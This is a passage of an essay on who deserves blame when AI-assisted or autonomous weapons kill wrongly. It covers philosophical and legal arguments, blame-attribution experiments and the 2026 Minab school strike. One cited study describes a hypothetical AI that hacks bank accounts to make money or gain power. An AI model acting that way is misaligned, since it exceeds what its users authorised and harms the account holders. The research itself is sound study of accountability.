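Nyholm denies that military robots act independently enough to support Sparrow's conclusion. Officers set a robot's goals, watch how it performs and stop using it if they are dissatisfied. He therefore describes the robot as collaborating with humans who supervise it. He compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult planned the robbery and would step in if necessary, so the adult is the one responsible.

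Sparrow uses child soldiers to support the opposite conclusion. Adults who send children into battle do not fully control them, and he says that nobody is responsible when the children kill civilians. This seems too generous to the adults, who deserve severe blame. But they deserve it largely because using child soldiers is wrong in itself, as bank robbery is. An officer who deploys a lawful, well-tested weapon has done nothing comparable, so neither analogy shows that the officer deserves blame if the weapon does not follow its orders.

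Nyholm's account therefore works best when a machine is doing what its supervisors want. He accepts that real responsibility gaps could arise if people lost control of a machine. In ordinary cases, he would work out which humans are most responsible by asking who supervised the machine, who could stop it, whose preferences it followed, who could best observe it and who understood how it worked. For the workshop strike, these questions lead to several people. The officer could have stopped the attack, but the supplier understood the software better and the commander set the pace.

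Himmelreich argues that commanders can be responsible, using a more exact definition of control. On this definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if the commander gave the order and would not occur otherwise. A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound controls whether it bombs that compound. A commander who orders it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets does not control whether it attacks a particular convoy, because in a similar situation it might choose another target or none. But the commander does control whether people in the region are at risk of attack.

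Himmelreich argues that controlling a risk can be enough for responsibility. He imagines a killer who switches on a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but is obviously responsible. Commanders usually have better intentions, so he claims only that they have to answer for taking the risk, and that they may also deserve blame if they took it negligently or recklessly.

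This reply establishes less than it may seem to, because the outcome the commander controls, whether "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed", is little more than whether the weapon is in use. Whether the commander deserves blame depends on how likely a wrongful attack was and what the mission could achieve.

Suppose tests show that a weapon wrongly attacks civilians in 1 of every 100 attacks, and a commander expects it to make 300 attacks. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The commander cannot know which attack will go wrong but can be almost certain that at least one will. If the error rate were 1 in 100,000, the probability would be only about 0.3 percent, and a wrongful attack would look much more like an accident.

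Sparrow's example of a weapon that deliberately kills surrendering soldiers is a harder case. Himmelreich says a weapon's bad intentions are one more risk a commander accepts. But a commander who knows how often a weapon misidentifies vehicles may have no reason to expect it to kill prisoners on purpose. The argument for a responsibility gap is most convincing for deliberate misconduct that careful testing gave no sign of.

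### Punishing a machine

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the claim that machines are not proper subjects of punishment. Punishing them might make sense because punishment can have purposes besides causing suffering, such as expressing condemnation or preventing a repeat of the harm. Courts already fine companies, which have no feelings. Walker-Munro and Assaad point out, however, that a human always decides whether a company will comply with the law. Engineers can also prevent a repeat by retraining faulty software, but this is closer to repair than to punishment.

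Sparrow acknowledges that a future machine might be able to suffer. People would then have to treat it as a moral person and mourn its destruction as they would a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war in place of soldiers. His premise is plausible for present systems, but less depends on it than the structure of his argument suggests, because being able to punish the machine would not excuse a maker or commander who had been reckless.

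### Shared and institutional responsibility

Sparrow considers one candidate at a time, so he can overlook harms for which several people are partly responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people and technical components often divide tasks in ways that make a harm hard to trace. Nobody in the workshop case foresaw or controlled the whole sequence. But the supplier could have tested the software on rural footage, the commander could have allowed more time, and the officer could have asked for another image. Any of these might have saved the mechanics. Blaming one person need not reduce the blame another deserves.

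Filler goes further and argues that any accountability gap created by military AI results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. He compares commanders to a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin during a negligent collision involving her ship. The Navy removes her from command because her duties include building a crew that acts responsibly without her. Commanders who use fast autonomous systems should likewise exercise judgment in advance, when they define targets, set limits and decide whether the system is predictable enough to use.

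This is a sensible way to assign duties, but it does not settle who deserves blame. A navy can remove a captain because it has lost confidence in her, which is far less serious than holding her guilty of killing. Blaming the institution also has limits. Himmelreich notes that organisations, like machines, may be able to make decisions without being capable of moral responsibility. If so, blaming "the army" would still leave a responsibility gap.

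Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but reject Sparrow's conclusion, because they think the benefits of some autonomous systems outweigh this drawback. Filler argues that a commander who refuses to use a system that would have reduced civilian deaths is also responsible for a foreseeable harm. This is a strong objection to an absolute ban based only on responsibility, provided that the system is more accurate in the conditions where the commander would use it.

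### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

The argument is weaker for decision-support systems, because an officer who can reject a recommendation has a form of control that Sparrow's commander lacks. Sparrow agreed that requiring human approval would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but he expected the requirement to weaken over time because a human operator slows a weapon down and needs a radio link that an enemy can jam.

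He also thought that part of the problem would remain even with human approval. In his example, software turns radar data into icons that show a fighter pilot which aircraft are friendly. If an icon is wrong, the pilot controls the missile but lacks the knowledge to use that control well. Matthias similarly argues that people cannot effectively supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them to follow.

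How much this excuses the officer depends on whether a useful check was available. An officer who skips an easy check deserves blame. Filler considers trusting an algorithm without question ethically equivalent to ordering an attack based on an unverified report. If the officer had no useful check, responsibility shifts to those who designed the procedure, such as the commander who allowed only ninety seconds. If everyone took reasonable care, nobody deserves blame, but the same would be true if a careful human analyst had mistaken the pipes for rockets.

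Decision-support systems rarely create a new kind of responsibility gap, although they can make it harder to find the people at fault. A weapon that acts alone is more likely to create one, especially if it keeps learning while in use and behaves in ways that testing could not have revealed.

### The retribution gap and the moral crumple zone

Even a convincing argument that nobody deserves blame may not satisfy the mechanics' families. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) argues that people who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and that as robots cause more harm, people will sometimes find none. He calls this mismatch the retribution gap.

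Kneer and Christen show that the argument combines the responsibility-gap argument with a psychological claim, that people want to punish someone. It therefore has the same weaknesses as the responsibility-gap argument. If the usual replies to that argument succeed, someone will deserve blame in most cases, though perhaps for a lesser wrong. Families who want to see a killer punished may learn that the only person at fault is a supplier who skipped a test. Whom people actually blame is a separate question, and in several experiments they have been willing to blame the machine itself.

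Danaher worries that an unsatisfied desire for punishment could lead to scapegoating and weaken trust in the rule of law. Kneer and Christen distinguish honest mistakes about blame from deliberate manipulation. People might mistakenly condemn an operator who took every precaution, or blame a robot and excuse the negligent person who deployed it. A manufacturer could also try to protect itself by encouraging the public to blame the robot.

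The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described a different problem, in which a human operator takes the blame for a system that he or she had little control over. She called this operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator shields the system and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields passengers from the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand and lost control. The pilots made serious errors, but blaming them alone hides how automation had shaped their task and skills.

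Manufacturers can encourage this kind of blame. Nyholm describes a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had not detected. Tesla promised to improve its sensors but maintained that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Whether this was fair depends on how well a driver can keep watching a car that normally drives itself. Google, by contrast, accepted some responsibility when one of its self-driving cars hit a bus that year.

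A retribution gap occurs when people want someone punished for a harm but no one deserves the blame. The families would face this gap if everyone involved in the workshop strike took reasonable care. A moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed for a harm that was not their fault, or blamed too heavily for a small share of the fault. The officer would be one if the commander's demand for speed caused the mistake but the army punished only the officer.

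A retribution gap can lead to a moral crumple zone when the public demands a culprit and the operator is the nearest person available. But one can also occur when someone else deserves the blame. Filler warns that senior leaders may plead ignorance of how a system works, which concentrates accountability on their subordinates. To prevent this, investigators have to examine the decisions of commanders and suppliers as well as the operator's last action. Such scrutiny would not help in a true retribution gap, where the state can offer the families only an explanation, an apology and compensation.

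### War crimes, command responsibility and state responsibility

Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, or *mens rea*, as well as a harmful act. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Under the statute, attacking civilians is a war crime if the attacker intended to direct the attack at them. An attack on a military target can also be a crime if the attacker knew it would cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. Some international judgments have treated recklessness as sufficient for related crimes, but ordinary carelessness is not enough.

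The officer in the workshop case probably did not commit a war crime, because he or she honestly believed that the building held rockets. The same legal result can arise without AI. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that they had not known they were striking a hospital. The supplier would be even harder to convict than the officer, because a programmer might not intend or even foresee a weapon's unlawful act (Human Rights Watch, 2015).

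Command responsibility is the legal liability of a superior who knew, or should have known, of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It normally requires a crime by a subordinate. Human Rights Watch argues that the doctrine is poorly suited to autonomous weapons because a machine cannot have the mental state that a crime requires. A similar problem arises in the workshop case, although the subordinate is human, because the commander cannot be liable for failing to prevent a crime if the officer did not commit one.

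Military rules often use "responsibility" more broadly. Himmelreich quotes a US Army regulation under which commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. That rule can justify removing a commander from a post, but it does not make every fatal mistake a crime. Commanders can also be liable for their own acts, such as deliberately sending a weapon to attack civilians. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) discusses legal scholar Neha Jain's proposal to fill the gap with existing doctrines about people who commit crimes through others. These doctrines fit a commander who uses a machine to commit a crime better than one whose machine makes an unexpected mistake.

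State responsibility does not depend on convicting anyone. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, including when they use an algorithm, and if that conduct violates international law, the state must stop the violation and make reparation. In the workshop case, the main legal question would be whether the armed forces did everything feasible to verify the target. If they did not, the state could owe reparation even if no individual had committed a war crime. But victims often have no court in which they can sue a foreign state, and compensation paid by the state does not punish the people at fault.

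Civil law offers another route to compensation. Walker-Munro and Assaad explain that negligence is often enough for civil liability, and that a claimant need only prove the case on the balance of probabilities, not beyond reasonable doubt. But many countries protect their armed forces and military contractors from claims over combat operations.

### Identifying who decided

All these legal routes require investigators to work out who did what. Walker-Munro and Assaad argue that this is especially difficult in a human-machine team because information flows in both directions. They illustrate the problem with three invented cases:

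- A pilot attacks a convoy because sensor drones have classified it as a military target. The vehicles are carrying refugees.
- A destroyer's automated defences correctly assess an approaching aircraft as harmless. The captain disagrees and shoots down an allied fighter.
- Enemy hackers make a patrol's armed robot display false warnings, and a soldier who relies on it kills a member of his own platoon.

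A human took the final action in all three cases, but the error began with the drones in the first, the captain in the second and the hackers in the third. Always blaming the last human to act would mean treating the captain and the misled pilot alike. Even Walker-Munro and Assaad call the convoy attack "human error", although the drones misread the data in their story, which shows how easily people can blame an operator for a machine's mistake.

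Even identifying who made the decision can be difficult. Walker-Munro and Assaad ask whether an officer really decides when software presents only one option the officer could reasonably accept, or whether the machine has already decided by how it presented the situation. Military and commercial secrecy may keep investigators from examining the software, and judges may be unable to understand it even if they gain access. Courts would also have to decide whether working with a machine had impaired the human's judgment, and what penalty would suit someone with little conscious control over the act.

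Walker-Munro and Assaad propose adapting Australia's "chain of responsibility" laws for heavy vehicles to avoid some of these problems. Under these laws, everyone involved in moving a shipment has a duty to make their own activities as safe as is reasonably practicable. After an accident, investigators examine the whole chain for breaches, which can lead to civil or criminal penalties. For a human-machine team, the chain would cover design, testing, purchase, training and deployment. The supplier of the workshop software might have breached its duty by testing too little on rural footage, and the commander by demanding forty decisions an hour. No court would need to establish whether the officer or the software "made" the decision.

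The proposal suits decision-support systems well, because their failures often result from several small omissions. Walker-Munro and Assaad acknowledge that it does little to overcome secrecy and that makers could escape liability for defects that no reasonably practicable test would have found. It could also produce moral crumple zones. Walker-Munro and Assaad say that a pilot who relies on an automated system without visually verifying the target should bear part of the punishment, but pilots often attack from too far away to see who is in a vehicle. A court should therefore establish that the pilot had a practicable way to check the target before punishing the pilot for not checking.

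## How people divide blame between humans and machines

Philosophers and lawyers rarely blame the machine itself, but many other people do. Psychologists study this mainly by having participants read vignettes, which are short invented stories, and rate how much blame each character deserves. Researchers change one detail between versions, such as whether a pilot is a human or an AI, and compare the ratings. They often report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

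### Launching or cancelling a drone strike

*AI in the Sky* (2019), by Malle and colleagues, reports three surveys about a planned missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the strike would endanger a child's life, and cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. Depending on the version, a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent decides whether to launch.

Only 72 percent of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, and only 51 percent about the drone. The results for machines therefore leave out people who did not accept that a machine could be judged morally, including almost half of those asked about the drone.

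These participants applied the same norms to all three agents. Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, draw the same conclusion from their wider research on life-and-death decisions. But the participants blamed the human pilot much more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, while they blamed the artificial agents about equally for either choice.

Malle and colleagues explain this by the pilot's place in a social structure, the chain of command. A pilot who launches is doing what superiors sent him or her to do, which partly justifies the risk to the child, but a pilot who cancels has no such justification. People less readily see a machine as part of this structure, so its superiors' wishes don't excuse it for launching or count against it for cancelling.

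A rival explanation is that people expect machines to be more utilitarian than humans. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, cite an earlier experiment by Malle's group in which robots received more blame than humans for failing to make the utilitarian choice. If the terrorist attack would kill several people, the utilitarian choice is to launch. This explanation then predicts more blame for machines that cancel, but the human received more blame for cancelling. The chain of command fits this result better, although the fit does not show that the chain of command caused it.

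### A war crime by a human or a robot pilot

If people saw machines as outside the chain of command, they might not hold an officer especially responsible for what a machine does. Kneer and Christen provide evidence on this from an experiment based on Sparrow's example of the bombed prisoners. In their vignette, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and its pilot kills a column of surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". The final sample was 307 people: 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany.

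Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. On a seven-point scale, they rated the robot less morally responsible than the human pilot (d = 0.62 in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany). Even so, the robot's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan.

Participants, by contrast, rated the general as more responsible when he had sent the robot, and the effect was similar in all three countries (d between 0.58 and 0.73). These results contradict a one-sentence claim in the paper's discussion that people partly excuse the superior of a machine.

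Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general and found no significant difference between the human team and the human-robot team. This does not prove that the teams were rated equally, but it suggests that much of the responsibility participants took off the pilot went to the general. Participants still held the general less responsible for the robot's crime than they held Woods, the human pilot, for his own.

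### Instructions and autonomy

In Carro and Lagnado's first study, a user asks an AI to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. Fifty participants rated blame from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78 and the user 45. A second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much of the harmful plan came from the user and how much from the AI.

| What the user specified | Blame for AI | Blame for user | AI as cause | User as cause |
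|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 | 62 | 82 |
| Only the goal of making money | 74 | 50 | 80 | 51 |
| Neither; the AI sought money to gain power | 73 | 49 | 78 | 48 |

People shifted most of the blame to the AI once it had chosen the illegal method. Letting it choose the goal as well barely changed how much they blamed it, even though an AI that seeks power seems far more dangerous.

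The ratings also count against a strong version of Malle and colleagues' explanation. An explicit instruction lowered the AI's blame by 26 points, so people do partly excuse a machine for following orders. Kneer and Christen's participants also blamed a general for what his robot did. A weaker version is still plausible, in which people think a machine is under someone's control but don't think it owes anyone obedience. They would then see cancelling a strike as disloyal in a pilot but not in a drone. Researchers could test this by varying whether a commander has ordered the strike, advised against it or left the choice open. If the explanation is right, the human pilot's extra blame for cancelling should disappear when no superior wanted the launch.

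In another study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. When the story included a developer, they also gave the developer a large causal role. Including the developer lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI.

All these stories make clear who did what, but the cause is ambiguous in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). Its four studies, with about 1,800 participants in total, concern a two-member team that processes bank loans and makes a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The human's partner is either another human or an AI, and the story doesn't indicate which of the two made the mistake.

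Participants held the human more responsible when the partner was an AI. The difference was 7 points on a 100-point scale in the first study (d = 0.24) and 9 to 14 points in the others (d = 0.40 to 0.71). It appeared for both serious and minor harm, and even when participants imagined themselves as the human. In that case, people who had done nothing wrong in effect accepted the role that Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

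Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as constrained by its role and the human as having discretion. Neither a tendency to see a mind in the AI nor a feeling that AI threatened participants' own worth explained the effect. The researchers did not preregister the studies (publicly commit to their analyses beforehand), but the effect recurred in all four.

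The way a machine's role is described can strongly affect how people assign responsibility. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* reports that as the AI's involvement in a vignette rose from low to high, the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale and the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. This is partly a result of the design, since the scenarios told participants how much authority the human had. But the AI gained more responsibility than the human lost, so participants were not just dividing a fixed amount.

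### Perceived mind and rank

Whether people see a mind in a machine may matter more when they judge the machine itself. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide 100 percent of the responsibility for incidents such as an AI labelling photos of Black people as gorillas. On average, they assigned about 8 percent to the AI, 40 to the programmer, 35 to the company and 17 to the government. People who thought the AI could plan or feel gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

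Joo then tried to make participants see the AI as having more of a mind. In a story about unfair vaccine distribution, one version of the AI was called Tay and described as "a tall 30-year-old male" who had a dog and liked coffee. The 163 participants rated each party's blame separately. They blamed Tay more than a nameless program (3.03 versus 2.36 on a seven-point scale), but did not blame the humans any less.

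In a final study, 101 participants again divided blame into shares totaling 100 percent. Giving the AI a name and a personality raised its share from 5.8 to 10.2 percent and lowered the company's from 29.5 to 23.2 percent. Joo used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction. With the usual two-tailed tests, neither change would have been significant at the 5 percent level.

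The evidence that a humanlike AI draws blame away from a company is therefore weak, and the effect appears only when participants must divide a fixed amount of blame. The manipulation also changed more than perceived mind. Tay "determined" who received the vaccine, whereas the nameless program "was used to determine" it, which implies that somebody else was in charge. The AI in the final study was described as one that "can make intentional decisions". Joo may therefore have partly measured the effect of autonomy, which would fit Nyilasy and colleagues' results. The data date from early 2022, before most people had talked to a chatbot.

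*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* suggests that seeing less moral agency in an AI could make people condemn it more, rather than less, because it can only do what its makers programmed. Participants did see less moral agency in an AI than in a human driver, but the proposed effect on condemnation is an interpretation that the experiment did not test.

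A machine's appearance and rank could also affect blame within a military team. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 people recruited through Facebook played a simple air-traffic game. An AI teammate advised them on routing aircraft around a danger zone. It looked like either a human or a machine and wore one, two or three stars, while the participant always had two. All the teammates made errors at the same rate.

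Participants blamed the three-star humanlike teammate more than the one-star version, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale overall and 0.92 in hard missions. Rank made no significant difference to blame for the machinelike teammates. In hard missions, participants blamed the one-star humanlike teammate 0.73 points less than the one-star machinelike one.

This pattern would support the idea that people fit an agent into a social structure only if it seems human, but participants may not have thought of the stars as rank. When Gall and Stanton asked whether each teammate was a leader or a follower, the number of stars had no effect on the answers. Gall and Stanton also conclude that people accept more blame when they work with low-ranking humanlike agents, although they asked only about the teammate's blame. Because the study had 31 participants and its rank manipulation apparently failed,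 it provides little evidence of how soldiers would treat a machine of higher rank.

### Delegating to avoid punishment

Giving a rating costs participants no money, so Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) used real payments in *Hiding Behind Machines*. Each of their 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether to submit their own answers or those of a substitute. The substitute was another participant for one group and, for the other, an algorithm that made as many errors as the people in the room. One randomly chosen answer then determined whether a third person received a bonus, and that person could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to four euros.

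After a bad result, people in the algorithm group received an average reward of 0.85 euros if they had relied on their own answers and 1.30 euros if they had delegated to the algorithm (p = .041). In the other group, delegating to a human made no significant difference to the reward (0.73 against 0.83 euros). Punishment here mostly meant a smaller reward.

This is modest evidence that machines help people escape punishment. Feier and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether delegation helped more in the algorithm group than in the human group, and a result that is significant in one group but not the other does not establish that the groups differ. Participants also did not seem to expect any advantage from the algorithm, since 56 percent delegated to it and 46 percent to a human, a difference that could easily be chance.

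*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes behaviour closer to deliberate evasion. Participants who involved an AI in deciding how much money to give another person gave significantly less, and those who assigned more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. Participants chose whether to use the AI, so the result does not show that it made them less generous. People who cared more about others used it more often, perhaps because they had more guilt to avoid.

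Feier and colleagues' results seem to contradict Kneer and Christen's, whose participants held a general more responsible for sending a machine than for sending a human. A difference between the situations could explain this. Woods committed a war crime on his own initiative, so participants had someone other than the general to blame. A human substitute who gets a puzzle wrong has done nothing blameworthy, so the delegator can shift little blame to them. If this explanation is right, delegating to a machine instead of a human reduces a commander's blame most when the result is an honest mistake, and increases it most when the result is an atrocity that a human subordinate would have been blamed for.

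### Felt responsibility among cadets and officers

How responsible operators feel may influence how carefully they decide. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) studied 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Participants acted as drone operators and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies, with or without an AI recommendation. After seeing the outcome, they rated their responsibility from −100 to 100.

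The average rating was 69.11 with the AI and 75.22 without it (p = .002). Time pressure lowered the average rating by less, from 73.26 to 70.82. The drop under time pressure was clearest in morally difficult scenarios, where an attack endangered civilians or infrastructure but holding back endangered allied troops.

A change of six points on a 200-point scale is small, and participants still felt mostly responsible. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the AI or of time pressure on participants' decisions, which varied with the scenario. Participants attacked in 96 percent of cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2 percent of cases where it was clearly not, and 60 percent of difficult cases.

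In *Split-Second Decisions*, a similar experiment with cadets and officers, some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to make the wrong choice when the AI recommended it, but time pressure did not increase this tendency. They felt less responsible when working with the AI, but appeared to correct for this when its advice was wrong. Operators may therefore feel least responsible when the advice looks sound, which is also when they have the least reason to check it.

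People feel much less responsible for an act when another person orders it. In *Only giving orders?*, participants rated their responsibility at 89 percent when they could choose freely whether to give someone an electric shock and 41 percent when a commander told them what to do. An AI's recommendation leaves the operator free to refuse, so it should reduce felt responsibility less. If operators found it hard to refuse in practice, they might feel even less responsible.

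Ratings may also reflect what participants think they ought to feel. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), by Berberian and colleagues, used an indirect measure: people perceive a shorter delay between an action and its effect when they feel in control. Participants perceived longer delays as the system became more automated, which suggests that their sense of control weakened. The experiment measured feelings of control, not moral responsibility, but its result is consistent with the cadets' ratings.

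The cadets felt less responsible with an AI than when deciding alone, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues' participants in the loan studies accepted more responsibility with an AI than with a human partner. Both results can be true if having any partner reduces a person's felt responsibility and a human partner reduces it more than an AI does. An experiment could test this by having the same officers decide with advice from an AI, with advice from a human analyst and alone.

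### Why the findings differ

*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* notes that research has reached no consistent conclusion about how people judge AI. Some of the clearest evidence that people blame machines more harshly than humans comes from studies of driving accidents. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), 198 people in one study and 317 in another read about crashes in which either a human driver or an automated car made the same mistake.

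In both studies, participants blamed the car somewhat more than the human. They blamed every driver less when the situation was difficult or unfamiliar. In the second study, blame averaged 73 out of 100 for simple situations, 61 for novel ones and 47 for complex ones. Participants still blamed the car more than the human in the novel and complex situations, but the result for simple situations was inconclusive.

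High expectations of machines do not obviously explain this, because participants thought the car was more likely than the human to make mistakes. However, they gave this opinion after reading about several crashes, which may have changed it. Franklin and colleagues think people might hold cars to a higher standard even if they expect cars to fall short of it.

The experiments differ in what they compare, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

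| Experiment | Harm | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin and colleagues | Driving mistake | Machine or human as driver | More blame for the machine |
| Kneer and Christen | Deliberate war crime | Machine or human as pilot | Less responsibility for the machine |
| Carro and Lagnado | Hacking for money | AI and user in the same story | More blame for whoever chose the method |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Mistake of unclear origin | Human beside an AI or another human | More responsibility for the human beside an AI |

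Only the driving and war crime experiments have directly conflicting results on how people blame a machine and a human for the same act. The kind of wrong may explain the conflict. A human who deliberately kills prisoners shows malice, which people may find harder to attribute to a robot. A driving mistake involves no malice, and people may regard a car that makes one as a defective product. This remains a hypothesis because no single experiment has varied both the agent and the intention across these settings.

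Results also depend on whom a study lets participants blame, because people who blame a machine less may blame the people behind it more. Franklin and colleagues asked only about the driver, so participants who were angry with a carmaker had no way to blame it. Gall and Stanton describe another experiment in which participants blamed an autonomous car less than a human driver for a similar accident, but blamed the manufacturer and the government more.

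Requiring participants to assign shares of blame that total 100 percent makes shifts in blame look larger. Separate ratings let participants blame both an operator and a supplier heavily, which is closer to how moral blame works. Dividing a fixed total suits questions about compensation, where several parties may have to split one bill.

Ratings of blame and causation usually rise and fall together, but not always. They were very similar in Franklin and colleagues' studies. In Carro and Lagnado's research, however, participants rated an AI that followed an instruction to hack accounts at 62 for causation and 47 for blame, while they rated the user slightly higher for blame than for causation. Answers to a questionnaire that asks who was "responsible" without explaining the term may therefore mix the two judgments.

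The claim that accidents seem more severe when a machine causes them has less support than the claims about blame. Gall and Stanton cite an experiment in which participants judged a crash caused by automation more harshly than an equally severe crash caused by a human, and thought its victims deserved more compensation. Participants may have been angry at the machine or its designers, or believed that a manufacturer could afford to pay more, without seeing the injuries as worse. Kneer and Christen's participants considered the killing of prisoners about equally wrong whoever did it. They rated wrongness, not severity, but the result gives no reason to expect people to see deaths in war as worse when a machine causes them.

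### Lay judgments and military inquiries

Vignettes can help predict how the public will react to the first reports of a strike, because news readers also judge from a few sentences. Readers will probably blame the machine more if they read that an AI "chose" a target than if they read that an officer used software to find it, even if both reports describe the same event. Officials who write the first account can therefore influence how readers assign blame without saying anything false.

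The experiments also offer a warning for formal judgments. Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causation often rely on common sense. Investigators may share the intuition that the human working with a machine must have been the one with discretion. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants held to that intuition even with no evidence about who had made the mistake.

Participants in a vignette study are given facts that a real inquiry would have to establish. In the irrigation workshop case, investigators would need to find out what the officer saw in ninety seconds, what the supplier knew about its training footage and whether anyone had warned the commander about the pace. They would have weeks or months, access to logs and witnesses, and a legal standard to apply. They might also face pressures that online participants don't, because they could belong to the same service as the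 people under investigation and their findings could end careers. The Belgian experiments recruited military personnel but asked them about their own responsibility, not a colleague's.

A ten-point difference on a scale is therefore not a reliable forecast of who will face a court martial. Armed forces could get better evidence by giving serving investigators two versions of a case file that differ only in whether software or a human analyst made the recommendation. Kneer and Christen observe that people tend to show less bias when they judge both versions of a case. An investigator can apply this without an experiment by asking whether the officer would seem equally careless if a trusted analyst had supplied the 91 percent figure.

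## Blame for the Minab school strike of February 2026

The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, resembles the invented strike on the irrigation workshop. In both cases, officers used decision-support software, and people approved the attack without noticing that the information about a building was wrong. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most accounts of the causes come from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

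### The strike and its investigations

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* identifies the weapon as the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to operate in this war. President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that on 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs the war, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

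Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in wars, has identified at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, but in April Minab's prosecutor lowered the figure to 156, including an unborn child. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote of more than 170 dead pupils and called the attack deliberate. Early accounts often described a girls' school, and *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) cites reports of at least 165 dead schoolgirls, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead students.

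A preliminary US military inquiry found in March that American forces were responsible, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. Investigators from outside Central Command then interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and submitted their findings in April. In a CNN report carried by KEYT, an official attributed the delay since then to the need to further examine failures that went back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July. As of mid-September, the administration had neither released them nor directly accepted responsibility, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. No disciplinary action or later release has come to light.

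On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard is lower than the one for proof at a criminal trial, and the report is not legally binding. The White House and the State Department rejected it.

### What the Maven Smart System does

US forces planned strikes in Iran with Palantir's Maven Smart System. Project Maven began with algorithms that sorted footage, but the system now does much more. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described it. He said the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It then identifies the unit best placed to attack a target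 and proposes how to attack, including the direction and the munitions.

The system can also suggest targets and help staff rank them, according to the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for the system. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, says that more than 179 data feeds flow into the system and that its capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after language models were added (GZERO Media, 2026).

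The system supplies information and makes recommendations. Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target (Defense One, 2026). None of the functions described above checks whether a database entry about a building is still correct.

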